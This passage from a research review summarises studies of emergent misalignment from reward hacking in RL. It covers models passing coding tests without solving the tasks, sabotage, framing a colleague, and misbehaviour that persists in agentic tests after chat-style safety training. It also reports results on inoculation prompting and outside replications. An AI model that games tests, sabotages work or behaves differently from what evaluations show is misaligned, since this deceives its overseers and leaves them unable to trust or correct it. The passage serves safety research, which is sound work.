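Conditional misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in Anthropic's coding environments, where the models learned to pass tests without solving the task. This reward hacking led to other misbehavior, including sabotage. The researchers then gave the models RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

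Dubiński and colleagues report that this training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. The safety data contained good behavior in chats but not in agentic tasks, the same gap that Anthropic found in its harmlessness training for Claude 4. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) note in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that more varied safety training did work.

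Inoculation also worked better here than in most of the fine-tuning experiments. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues point out that these models trained on their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning, both of which tended to help in the fine-tuning tests. The evaluations left out the inoculation instruction, so the 75% to 90% reduction is weak evidence of how the models behave when a prompt resembles that instruction. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the instruction to finished transcripts and used them for SFT, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

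Researchers outside Anthropic have only partly reproduced these results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Many runs produced reward hacking, but misalignment varied widely between models and tests. One 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of the standard questions but misbehaved in 65% of cases in a test of whether it would frame a colleague. A developer using only the standard questions would have missed most of this misbehavior, even though the model had received no safety training that could have hidden it.

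Their inoculation results were unclear. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six different instructions, and in two of the tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of coding tasks with flawed graders. The models learned to hack and did so in some unfamiliar environments too, but showed essentially no other misbehavior. Both models did become misaligned after SFT on bad examples. The results may differ from those of earlier studies because these models discovered the hacks themselves. The earlier studies described the hacks in prompts or training documents, which may have linked hacking to a malicious character.

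Neither group reports adding chat-style safety training after the models had learned to hack, so their experiments can't confirm or refute the finding that such training leaves misbehavior in agentic tasks.
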